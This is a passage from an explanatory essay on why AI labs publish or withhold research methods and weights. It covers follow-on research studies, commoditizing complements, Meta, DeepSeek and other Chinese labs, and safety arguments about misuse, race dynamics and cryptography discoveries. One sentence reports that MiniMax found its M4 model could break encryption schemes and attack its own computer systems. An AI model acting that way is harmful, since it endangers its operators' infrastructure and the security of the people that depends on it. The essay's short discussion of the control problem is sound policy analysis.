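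These large effects may be overestimates. A simple comparison without the journal-issue method gives an increase of only about half a percentage point in the chance of publishing again, compared with more than eight in the table. Shvadron suggests that outsiders may avoid topics a company is already working hard on, which would make the simple estimate too low. The method may also pick up unusually valuable attention, from readers in distant fields who came across the paper by accident and saw a new use for it. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither shows that an ordinary citation is worth this much, so the study is better evidence that follow-on research helps than of how much it helps.

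Shvadron found that, on average, researchers whose work attracted more follow-on research were more likely to remain with the company. This seems to contradict the worry that papers advertise staff to rivals. But Shvadron counts researchers as having stayed only if they were still publishing there ten years later, so someone who stayed and stopped writing papers is counted as having left. Since outside attention also encourages authors to publish again, part of the apparent difference in retention may be a difference in who kept publishing.

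#### When companies benefit

Outside research can give a company ideas, or it can show managers that their own scientists' work is promising. Shvadron found evidence of both. Follow-on research increased both the number of researchers who later filed patents citing it and the number who filed patents that didn't cite it. Validation seemed to matter more for less prominent scientists, whose work managers presumably find harder to judge. This fits LeCun's advice to watch how outsiders respond.

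The gains in later patenting were larger when the company held a related patent and when it had done the original research without university partners. They were also larger in less explored fields, where one more paper is more likely to draw outsiders to a new subject. They may also have been larger where governments paid for much of the research, but the evidence for this is weaker. Shvadron does not claim that these conditions caused the larger gains.

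A company also needs a use for what outsiders discover. In 2004, researchers at Bell Labs, then part of the telecommunications company Lucent, published a way to control how liquids behave on finely structured surfaces. Lucent hoped to use it in batteries. Outsiders cited the paper 274 times, and many of them developed the method for miniature laboratories on a chip. More than 2,400 patents cite the resulting research, and none belongs to Bell Labs or Lucent. Shvadron suggests the new applications had little to do with Lucent's business.

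Adobe had a better experience with video editing. In 2008 it published tools that depended on separating the objects in a video, which existing methods did badly. University researchers then developed better algorithms for the problem. Adobe later used some of these as benchmarks in a patent for its own technique, so the outside research gave it strong methods to compare against, though not a finished product.

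### Whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Shvadron's study compares published papers that attracted more follow-on research with those that attracted less, so it does not compare publishing with secrecy. Shvadron acknowledges that the benefits a company gets from follow-on research may not fully offset its losses to rivals. In a separate comparison of whole companies, those whose papers led to more patents by others, through follow-on research, later published and patented less themselves, though this is only a correlation.

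The data also end in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The main sample leaves out conference papers, and AI researchers publish most of their important work at conferences. Shvadron found similar patterns among conference papers, but the journal-issue method does not work for them, so that evidence is weaker.

The benefits of publishing can also be slow to reach the lab. Companies' patents first cited follow-on research an average of 8 to 13 years after the original paper, depending on how many steps separated the two. AI moves faster, partly because researchers post papers online months before a conference reviews them. But a lab that expects its lead to last only about a year may not care much about benefits that take even three years to arrive.

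Jee and Sohn took 5,835 papers that 86 companies published in leading AI conferences and journals between 2006 and 2016, and looked for patents that cited later research building on them. Each additional follow-on paper was associated with an increase of about 2.3% in the rate at which the publishing company filed such patents, and about 0.7% in the rate for everyone else. The publishing company therefore seemed better placed than a typical outsider to exploit research that built on its own ideas.

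In total, however, Jee and Sohn recorded only 146 cases in which the original company filed a patent linked to follow-on research, and more than 5,300 in which someone else did, about 36 times as many. Some imbalance is inevitable when one company is compared with the rest of the world, and many of the outsiders were probably not competitors. Patent counts also exclude methods that companies use secretly in their own data centres. Even so, other people owned most of the inventions that grew out of these papers.

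Deep learning in the early 2010s met several of the conditions under which Shvadron found larger gains. The field was young, companies did much of the research, and academics were eager to work on it. Deep learning meets fewer of these conditions now. In a crowded field, a paper is less likely to attract people who would otherwise work on something else.

Few academics can afford the computing needed to improve a technique that works only at the scale of a frontier model. Rival labs can, but they have good reason to keep their improvements secret, so the lab that published the method may get little research back.

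Outsiders can still contribute ideas that they cannot afford to test fully. LeCun describes a poor doctoral student who cannot try a promising method on a large dataset, and publishes it so that someone richer can. The attention mechanism moved from Montreal to Google in roughly this way. A lab can use such ideas without publishing its own best methods, but it may hear of them sooner if academics are working on problems it has described.

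### Whether internal review could replace outside review

A very large lab could try to get the benefits of peer review internally. It may employ more experts on a subject than a conference could find to review a paper. Its own reviewers can inspect the code, data and failed experiments, and they have the computers to repeat an expensive result, whereas most conference reviewers see only the paper. Internal review could well be better at catching mistakes in the training of a frontier model.

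Independence is a harder problem, because internal reviewers may depend on the same managers as the people they review and may share their assumptions about which methods work. A former employee of Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, wrote in 2023 that Google had for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition. According to Shvadron's summary of that account, senior researchers sat on the promotion committees, but the committees had limited ability to judge scientific quality. If so, Google chose to rely partly on outside opinion even though it had many experts of its own.

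A lab could reward its staff for finding faults in each other's work, or have two teams test the same claim separately. It can also get some outside judgment without revealing its methods, by releasing a model and seeing how well it does with customers and on public tests. This shows whether the whole system works, but not which of its techniques made the difference, or whether a simpler one would have done as well. A lab could go on using an expensive and useless technique for years if the rest of the model was good enough.

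LeCun accepts that publishing matters less as research approaches a product, because the work then depends on company-specific know-how. But he also argues that no group working in secret will solve the hardest problems in AI, and that any problem a lab can solve in secret was probably not very difficult. His argument is nearly impossible to disprove, because any problem solved in secret can be counted as evidence that it was easy. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023 and has released much better models since, so secrecy evidently does not stop progress. It may slow progress, but nobody can observe how quickly the same lab would have advanced if it had published its methods.

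By this reasoning, a lab should publish early ideas that outsiders can test cheaply, but has much less reason to publish the details of its latest model. It would also lose little by delaying papers by a few months, because most of the benefits of follow-on research take years to arrive. The main loss would be early criticism, which is most useful while the researchers are still working on the problem.

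## Publishing as a way to weaken rivals and shape the industry

Some companies can benefit from rivals' use of their published methods, which the explanations so far treat as a drawback that a lab accepts in return for something else. When many firms can make a product, its price falls, which helps a company that buys the product or sells something that goes with it. When outsiders build with a company's tools, the company gets better tools and a supply of people who already know how to use them.

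### Giving away what rivals sell

In his *Joel on Software* post *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky asked why large public companies paid teams of programmers to write software that anyone could use for free. His answer was that smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements. Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other, so cheap flights to Miami fill the city's hotels. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be as cheap as possible. Their price falls to the lowest sustainable level, the commodity price, when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods.

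In one of his examples, IBM carefully documented how the parts of its personal computer fitted together and published the details in a reference manual. Other companies could then make memory cards and hard drives for it, and cheap add-ins made people more willing to buy the computer.

Suppose a shop expects an online advertising campaign to bring in $100, before it pays for an AI model to design the advert and for space to show it. One company charges $40 to use its model, so the shop will pay at most $60 for the space. Then the company that sells the space releases an equally good model that anyone can offer, and competition pushes the price down to the $5 it costs to run.

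| For one million campaigns | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the model, per campaign | $40 | $5 |
| Most a shop would pay for advertising space | $60 | $95 |
| Revenue from selling the model | $40 million | $5 million |
| Highest possible revenue from selling space | $60 million | $95 million |

If the model cost $20 million to train, the advertising company gains up to $15 million. But if it can raise its prices by only half of what the shops save, it collects an extra $17.5 million and loses $2.5 million. A company that relied on selling the model would have lost most of its income by publishing.

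The advertising company could get much of this gain without disclosing anything, by offering its model free to anyone who buys ad space. Microsoft gave away its Internet Explorer browser without publishing the code. Openness also protects against a later price rise, because no single supplier controls the product. According to Spolsky, this gave Netscape a reason to release its own browser's code even though Microsoft's browser was already free. With a browser monopoly, Microsoft could have made browsing more expensive in other ways, such as by charging more for Windows.

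Publishing a paper weakens rivals much less than releasing open weights, because the paper's readers still have to pay for training. A paper brings prices down only if several rich companies use it to build competing products. The Transformer paper eventually had that effect, but Google published it in 2017, when hardly anyone was selling large language models, so making them cheaper was probably not the plan. It was probably not the reason for FAIR's decision to publish in 2013 either.

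The strategy can also backfire if a company gives away one product and has no other that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Other companies cloned IBM's computer with the help of IBM's documentation, Microsoft licensed its operating system to them, and the computer soon became a commodity. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, but it promoted free software and developed Java, a programming language whose programs run on any company's machines. That made Sun's hardware easier to replace.

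Spolsky admitted that Netscape's managers probably didn't understand any of this. He thought it more likely that the developers wanted to release the code and that their plan happened to suit the company. The same may be true of AI labs, so evidence that openness served a company's interests does not show that its managers chose openness for that reason.

### Getting outsiders to use the company's tools

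In 2004, Google's Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat published a paper on MapReduce, the company's system for spreading a large computing job over thousands of ordinary machines. To count how often each word appears in a billion web pages, for instance, each machine counts the words in its own share of the pages (the "map" step). The system then sends all the counts for a given word to one machine, which adds them up (the "reduce" step). If a machine breaks down, the system gives its work to another.

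Google published its MapReduce method but kept the code private. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building an open-source search engine, used the MapReduce paper and an earlier one on Google's file storage to write their own version. This became Hadoop, which Yahoo backed from 2006 and which Facebook and many other companies adopted. Hadoop became a standard industry tool based on Google's idea, but Google neither controlled nor used it. Engineers who knew Hadoop had to learn a different system when they joined Google. When Google began selling cloud computing, many potential customers had already built their software around Hadoop, and in 2015 Google launched a service to run it for them.

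In November 2015, Google released the code of TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, along with a paper describing it. The first public version ran on only one machine, while Google's internal version could use many. Outsiders could still learn the tool that Google's researchers used, report its faults and add features. Students who learned on TensorFlow needed less training if Google later hired them. TensorFlow also complemented Google's cloud business, which rented out AI chips that Google had designed to work with the software.

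Facebook's alternative, PyTorch, came from its research lab, as Heise's *FAIR* notes. Early versions of TensorFlow made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch, released in 2017, ran each step as the program reached it, which made mistakes easier to find. Many researchers switched to it. In 2019 Google changed TensorFlow to work in much the same way by default, and in January 2020 OpenAI made PyTorch its standard tool.

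Facebook earned nothing directly when OpenAI chose PyTorch, but it benefited in other ways. Chip makers had to support PyTorch if they wanted to sell to AI labs, which gave Facebook more choice of hardware. Facebook's researchers could also run most new academic code without rewriting it. Nobody has reliably measured these benefits, and Facebook's competitors gained equally from some of them.

Releasing the first popular tool doesn't guarantee lasting influence either, as TensorFlow's decline among researchers shows. Open weights follow a similar pattern. Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023, and many developers adapted them. But by mid-2025, more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 based on Llama, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. These counts are a poor measure of how much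 useful work outsiders did, since adapting a model can take an afternoon, but they suggest that developers move on quickly when something better appears.

### What Meta said about papers and about weights

Meta's executives gave different reasons for publishing research and for releasing weights. LeCun talked mostly about research. At an event for FAIR on 30 November 2023, he said, "If you do [AI research] in secret, you fall behind." He also said there was "really no commercial downside" to letting other people use Meta's AI. Verdict, which took the remarks from Bloomberg, reported that he and Mike Schroepfer, a senior research fellow at Meta, thought growing secrecy at other companies would delay progress.

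The claim about falling behind is a version of the argument that outside criticism and follow-on research improve a lab's work. It has not held up well as a general rule, since OpenAI stopped publishing its main methods and still stayed ahead of Meta. The commercial claim is more plausible, at least for Meta, which earned nearly all its money from advertising. But "no downside" was too strong even then, because OpenAI could learn from FAIR's papers as easily as any university could, and ChatGPT competed with Meta's assistant for people's time.

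Zuckerberg talked mostly about model weights. On a call with investors in February 2024, he described Meta's long-standing strategy of releasing general infrastructure while keeping specific products proprietary. He said outside developers would find flaws in Llama and make it cheaper to run, and that Meta could use other companies' innovations more easily if they standardised on Llama. He added that open projects help with recruitment, and that Meta's own data and products would still set it apart from companies using the same model.

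Zuckerberg made the case at greater length in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in July 2024. Much of it was about dependence on other companies. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want a competitor's closed AI model to put Meta in the same position. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook several companies' closed versions of Unix. To follow the same path, Llama needed outside tools and chips designed to run it, which nobody would make if only Meta used the model.

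Zuckerberg expected AI to remain so competitive that releasing any one model would give away only a small advantage. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not sell access to models. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that releasing Llama therefore did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research.

Zuckerberg's best evidence came from computer hardware. In 2011 Facebook began publishing its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project. He wrote that this had saved the company billions of dollars, because suppliers standardised on its designs. The figure is his own, but the mechanism is the one Spolsky described. Facebook bought a lot of servers and sold none, so it gained when more factories could make them.

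The server designs are also closer to a published method than Llama is. Heise notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept Llama as open source, partly because Meta gives no information about the training data. Meta did publish a long paper on the design and training of Llama 3.1 in the same month as the letter. But unlike LeCun's argument, which gives priority to publishing the paper, Zuckerberg's reasons mainly support releasing the weights, and a company could accept them and still keep its training methods secret.

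Outsiders did improve Llama for free. In a leaked memo published in May 2023, a Google employee warned that open models were catching up with Google's "astonishingly quickly". The employee considered Meta the clear winner, because most of the outside work built on its design and Meta could put the results straight into its products. But Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, observes that while Llama gave Meta influence, rivals earned more revenue by selling access to their closed models. When the article appeared, Meta had been mixing open and proprietary releases for a year.

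### Why DeepSeek publishes

The Chinese lab DeepSeek sells access to its models, so Zuckerberg's argument about revenue does not apply to it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, which at first paid for all of DeepSeek's research. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model with a paper on a new form of attention that needed only 5 to 13% of the usual memory. That July, an interviewer asked Liang whether competitors would simply copy it.

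Liang replied that any advantage from secrecy is temporary when a technology is changing this fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gained know-how from each project. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates him as adding that publishing papers does "not cost us anything", while Fortune (2025) has a milder translation, that publishing causes no significant losses.

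The milder version is easier to defend. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the paper's training setup to his own models. Liang said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money. If a competitor needs six months to reproduce a method and DeepSeek has a better one by then, DeepSeek loses little by publishing. This depends on the team staying together and continuing to invent. But American labs also have far more chips than DeepSeek, so a method that makes training or running a model more efficient could save them more money than it saves DeepSeek.

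Liang also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. He said that technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness earned the company respect and attracted staff. He wanted Chinese companies to contribute to the technology they had long borrowed from the West. He also hoped other businesses would build products on DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research.

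#### What DeepSeek gets back

DeepSeek also uses methods that its competitors publish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its current family of models, describes an improvement to hyper-connections, a design by researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A neural network passes information through many layers, and hyper-connections give that information more channels to travel along. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Its solution restricts the grid of numbers that controls how the channels mix. No number can be negative, and each row and column must add up to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal as it passes from layer to layer. Because DeepSeek published this solution, ByteDance can use it too.

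The V4 models also use Muon, a training procedure that an independent researcher and his collaborators introduced and the Beijing lab Moonshot AI adapted for large language models. Moonshot, in turn, used DeepSeek's attention design in its Kimi K2 model, and Zhipu, another Chinese lab, used a later version in GLM-5. These exchanges are better evidence than counts of adapted models because in each one a competitor spent its own money to test a published idea at full scale.

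#### How an open lab makes money

In May 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time. The round totaled 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang. A transcript of his meeting with investors later leaked. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic, according to Linas, but some of its figures match ones the company had already published.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from business customers. These customers must be paying to use the models on DeepSeek's servers, since a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself pays DeepSeek nothing. Paying makes sense because the largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and few companies have the hardware or skill to run it cheaply. DeepSeek calculated in early 2025 that its R1 model could in theory bring in $562,027 a day, for a profit of 545% on computing costs.

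Liang told the investors not to expect such margins to last. In the extracts in The Low Down, he says that only time and cost separate one model company from another, so none can make a windfall and the most efficient will earn a bit more than the rest. If he is right, DeepSeek gives up little by publishing its methods. But if a company can charge much more for the best model for years, DeepSeek is giving away something valuable. Publishing also helps its most direct competitors, the companies that sell access to DeepSeek's models. The V4 report describes much of the software that makes the models cheap to run, and those companies can use it to match DeepSeek's prices.

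Liang's promise of openness has become slightly weaker. When an interviewer pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and the French lab Mistral had moved away from openness, Liang said flatly that DeepSeek would not. In 2026, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he told investors that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open.

### How much Chinese labs disclosed in 2026

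DeepSeek was still publishing its methods in detail in 2026. The V4 report gives the equations for the new attention design and describes how the team dealt with unstable training. It also explains how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single model. At a text length of one million tokens (words or parts of words), the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. A competitor would learn a great deal from the report, but not enough to reconstruct the training data.

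Other Chinese labs also published reports on their main models. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for coding agents, cites Zhipu's February report on GLM-5 and Moonshot's July report on Kimi K3.

These labs usually explain their techniques more fully than their costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, compares what companies have disclosed about their models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all said how much text they used for training, but not the number of chips, the hours or the cost. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, did give these figures for one stage of training its M1 model, which used 512 chips for three weeks and cost about $530,000.

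Alibaba seems to have cut back the most on publishing its methods, though the evidence is thin. It published a technical report on Qwen3 in 2025. *AutoLab* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, cites only blog posts for the later Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. But it also cites only web pages for two of Moonshot's models, and Moonshot later published the Kimi K3 report.

Alibaba has meanwhile become more open with its weights. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model as unavailable. In August 2026, however, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of the even larger Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). This makes commercial sense because Alibaba's cloud business rents out computers and can profit when people run the model, whether or not Alibaba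 explains how to train one.

| Lab | Account of methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Detailed report on V4 | Open, with stricter approval for the strongest future models |
| Zhipu | Report on GLM-5 | GLM-5 open |
| Moonshot | Report on Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.5 open |
| Alibaba | Report on Qwen3 in 2025; possibly only blog posts for some later models | Qwen3-Max closed; Qwen3.8-Max release announced |
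| MiniMax | Unusually full figures for M1 in 2025 | M4 released in 2026 without some capabilities |

Several of these labs have also begun to attach conditions to their models. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free") reported in September 2026 that Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were turning their open licences into a way to charge customers. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the general release of M4 and offered them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. The company had found that M4 could break published encryption schemes and attack its own computer systems.

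On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out its own conditions for open releases in a 12-page policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model approved for use on DeepSeek's servers will need separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek still defends openness in the policy, partly on the grounds that it speeds up academic research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

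DeepSeek's policy commits it less firmly to publishing methods than to releasing weights. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, which summarizes the model's architecture, size and training data, with every release. But according to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it will publish a technical report only where appropriate. DeepSeek could therefore keep releasing weights while publishing much less about how it made them, without breaking its policy.

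### Companies that lead or sell models

*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reported that when Zuckerberg published his letter, doubters argued that Meta had embraced openness because it was late to AI and wanted to upset a market that others led. On this view, openness is a tactic for companies that are behind or make their money elsewhere, and the leading sellers of AI models have no reason to publish.

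The record mostly supports the doubters. Google was a leader when it published the Transformer, but it made its money from search advertising. DeepSeek sells access to its models, but the V4 report estimates that they trail the best closed models by about three to six months. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field and depend on selling models, and they generally keep their best ones closed. It is hard to find a company in their position that still publishes its most valuable methods.

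A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, because the leader may already know something better, and it can gain a lot if others in the same position publish too. Suppose five trailing labs each find one useful improvement a year and the leader finds three. If none of them publish, each trailing lab has a third as many improvements as the leader. If the five trailing labs publish, each has five. The leader can read their papers too, so it has eight, but each trailing lab now has more than half as many. The gap is even smaller if the leader had already found some of the same improvements. If the leader also published, it would help the others catch up and get nothing in return that it couldn't already read. Openness could therefore persist among Chinese labs without spreading to the companies ahead of them.

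The complement argument does apply to companies that sell models, but it gives them a reason to publish things other than their training methods. A model is more useful when it is easy to connect to a customer's files and software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for making such connections, and OpenAI adopted it a few months later. Both companies gain if connecting a model to other software costs almost nothing, and neither has to reveal how it trains its models.

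Nvidia is in the opposite position, because it sells the chips that most labs use for training. It has released the Nemotron series of models with their weights, detailed accounts of the training and much of the data. Any company that uses this material to train its own model may buy more of Nvidia's chips. This gives Nvidia a stronger commercial reason to publish training methods than most of the labs that invent them have, even though it is neither behind in its main market nor short of money.

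## The case for withholding methods on safety grounds

A lab may have good commercial reasons to publish a method and still withhold it because someone could use it to cause harm. Nobody can take back a published method. A company that sells access to a model can block an abusive customer or switch the model off, but it can't control who reads a published paper, and readers keep what they learn.

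Some readers of a published method may want to do harm, and others may be careless. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The graduate student who released it in 1988 expected it to be harmless, but it spread far more aggressively than he intended.

Another argument for withholding methods is that publishing them helps labs build more capable systems sooner and helps weaker labs catch up with the leader. If safety work doesn't speed up by as much, researchers may not finish it before those systems arrive.

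But a paper that helps people cause harm may also help others prevent it, so the case for withholding depends on the method and on who could use it.

### When a paper helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, asked whether publishing a finding would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. A paper makes little difference to attackers who would have found the method anyway, and none to those who can't understand or apply it. It most helps attackers with enough skill to use the method but not to discover it, a range of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

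Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a paper describes a new way to automate fraud.

| Possible attacker | Chance of having a working version without the paper | Chance with the paper | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Criminal group with some programmers | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| State laboratory | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Who benefits also depends on what the lab releases. Code and open weights help people with less skill or money, while a scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that had nearly reached it. A paper on training very large models is therefore little direct help to a small criminal group, though others may later use it to build cheaper tools.

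Defenders gain from a paper if it tells them something new and a remedy exists that they can put in place cheaply. Papers about flaws in ordinary software usually meet these conditions. The software's maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so security researchers normally give the maker some warning and then publish the flaws they find.

Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal.

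Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembles the problem with the locks. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and no software update can change that. A program that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

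This conclusion rests on examples, with no measurement of how often it holds. It also leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, which might outweigh the extra misuse. Some of today's most serious AI risks involve models that find software flaws, which defenders can often fix, so the balance between attackers and defenders may now vary more with the kind of misuse.

### Short-term benefits and a closer race

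In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came to different conclusions about the near and the distant future. He thought that in the short term openness would put existing techniques into wider use at little cost, but that the effect would be small because most of them were already public. Over a somewhat longer period, greater openness by a lab would probably speed up AI research, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm. He made exceptions for certain applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons.

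Bostrom's long-term worry was about AI systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. Getting such systems to do what their designers intend is what he called the control problem, and faster progress would leave less time to solve it. Safety researchers already shared much of their work, so extra openness would speed up safety research less than other AI research. But he expected this effect to be modest, and he was more concerned that openness would make the race between labs closer.

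If every lab knows the same algorithms, the leader's remaining advantages are mostly computing power and data. Suppose the leader has built a very powerful system and needs another six months to make it safe. With a 12-month lead, it can do that work and still finish first. If publishing its methods has cut the lead to two months, a less careful rival can overtake it during the delay. The leader would face a similar problem if the safety measures made its system much slower.

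A larger number of competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. Suppose each of *n* labs has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, and that the labs decide independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

If each lab independently has a 10% chance of recklessly publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one does so is 27% for three labs and 65% for ten. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and one lab's recklessness could easily make the others less careful.

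The weak point in this argument is that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Openness may remove the option to pause, but a company that withholds its methods might spend its entire 12-month lead building a more powerful system.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend lives, a delay would seriously harm people alive now. Bostrom thought that someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about how soon the benefits arrive.

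He also noted that the downsides of openness are smaller while very powerful AI is still far off, because today's methods will have spread by the time it arrives. A lab could therefore publish at first and stop later, as Ilya Sutskever had suggested for OpenAI in a private email in January 2016. But Bostrom cautioned that if a lab can abandon openness whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

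### How OpenAI and Anthropic put the argument into policy

OpenAI adopted much the same plan in its 2018 Charter. The company said it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and said GPT-2 might be an early case of the concerns in that sentence. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version.

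But OpenAI also published a technical paper, so it withheld the finished model much more than the method. It admitted some researchers could reproduce its results, and said delaying the model's release would give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners the larger versions to study. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters.

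That same month, about six months after OpenAI first withheld GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy to show that holding it back was futile. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article, says that neither student had a background in language modelling and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

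In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but says it led the company to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing more capable systems in steps so that society can adjust to each one. He is probably right about GPT-2, which often produced incoherent text, but the episode is weak evidence about models that can do far more. Iterative deployment also doesn't require a company to publish its methods, since people can get used to a product without knowing how it was made.

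The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with its sentence on publishing unchanged. That sentence's claim that OpenAI publishes most of its research is out of date, and its expectation of less publishing has come true. Altman's principles, published in April 2026, include no commitment to publish research. OpenAI (2026) named these principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its public policy work.

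Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took a stricter position from early on. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It does publish safety research. The policy covers methods with no obvious criminal use, so it reflects concern about the pace of progress more than the fear of misuse behind the GPT-2 decision.

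Anthropic's practice in December 2026 still seems to fit the policy. The company's *Research* page lists 50 posts on alignment (making models behave as intended) and 35 on interpretability (studying how models work internally). It has sections on economics, engineering and several other subjects, but none on training new models. However, the page doesn't state a policy, and the engineering posts may include some useful methods.

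Keeping methods secret addresses only one of the ways Anthropic could speed up AI development. The company also sells some of the world's most capable models, which show competitors what is possible and give them a reason to invest more. Because secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, its motives are harder to judge.

### Withholding discoveries about encryption

By 2026 the labs' models had become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. This was a more immediate danger, and the labs had to decide what to publish about it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

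On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced more serious discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

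Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery and said that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions still apply, although the companies were withholding ways to break codes rather than ways to train models. Defenders can switch to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses, but they need time to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Defenders can begin this work after a general warning, whereas attackers would benefit much more from the details.

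Even a general warning has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Other capable labs also learned from the warning that there was something to find.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supported careful disclosure of such discoveries but opposed slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI labs. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography, and she also has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

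Goldwasser's argument is compatible with keeping details secret while defenders prepare, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay to justify continuing their own tests. But if she is right, secrecy can only give defenders more time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which lends her view some support, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones.

### The safety case for publishing

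Secrecy can also make AI more dangerous. A developer soon notices if a system is less capable than expected, because it fails at its tasks. A hidden safety problem may not show up until it causes harm, so the developer can more easily believe the system is safe when it isn't. Bostrom thought outsiders might correct this bias. He added that they may put more of their effort into safety, since it benefits everyone and they have less to gain from making one company's product more powerful.

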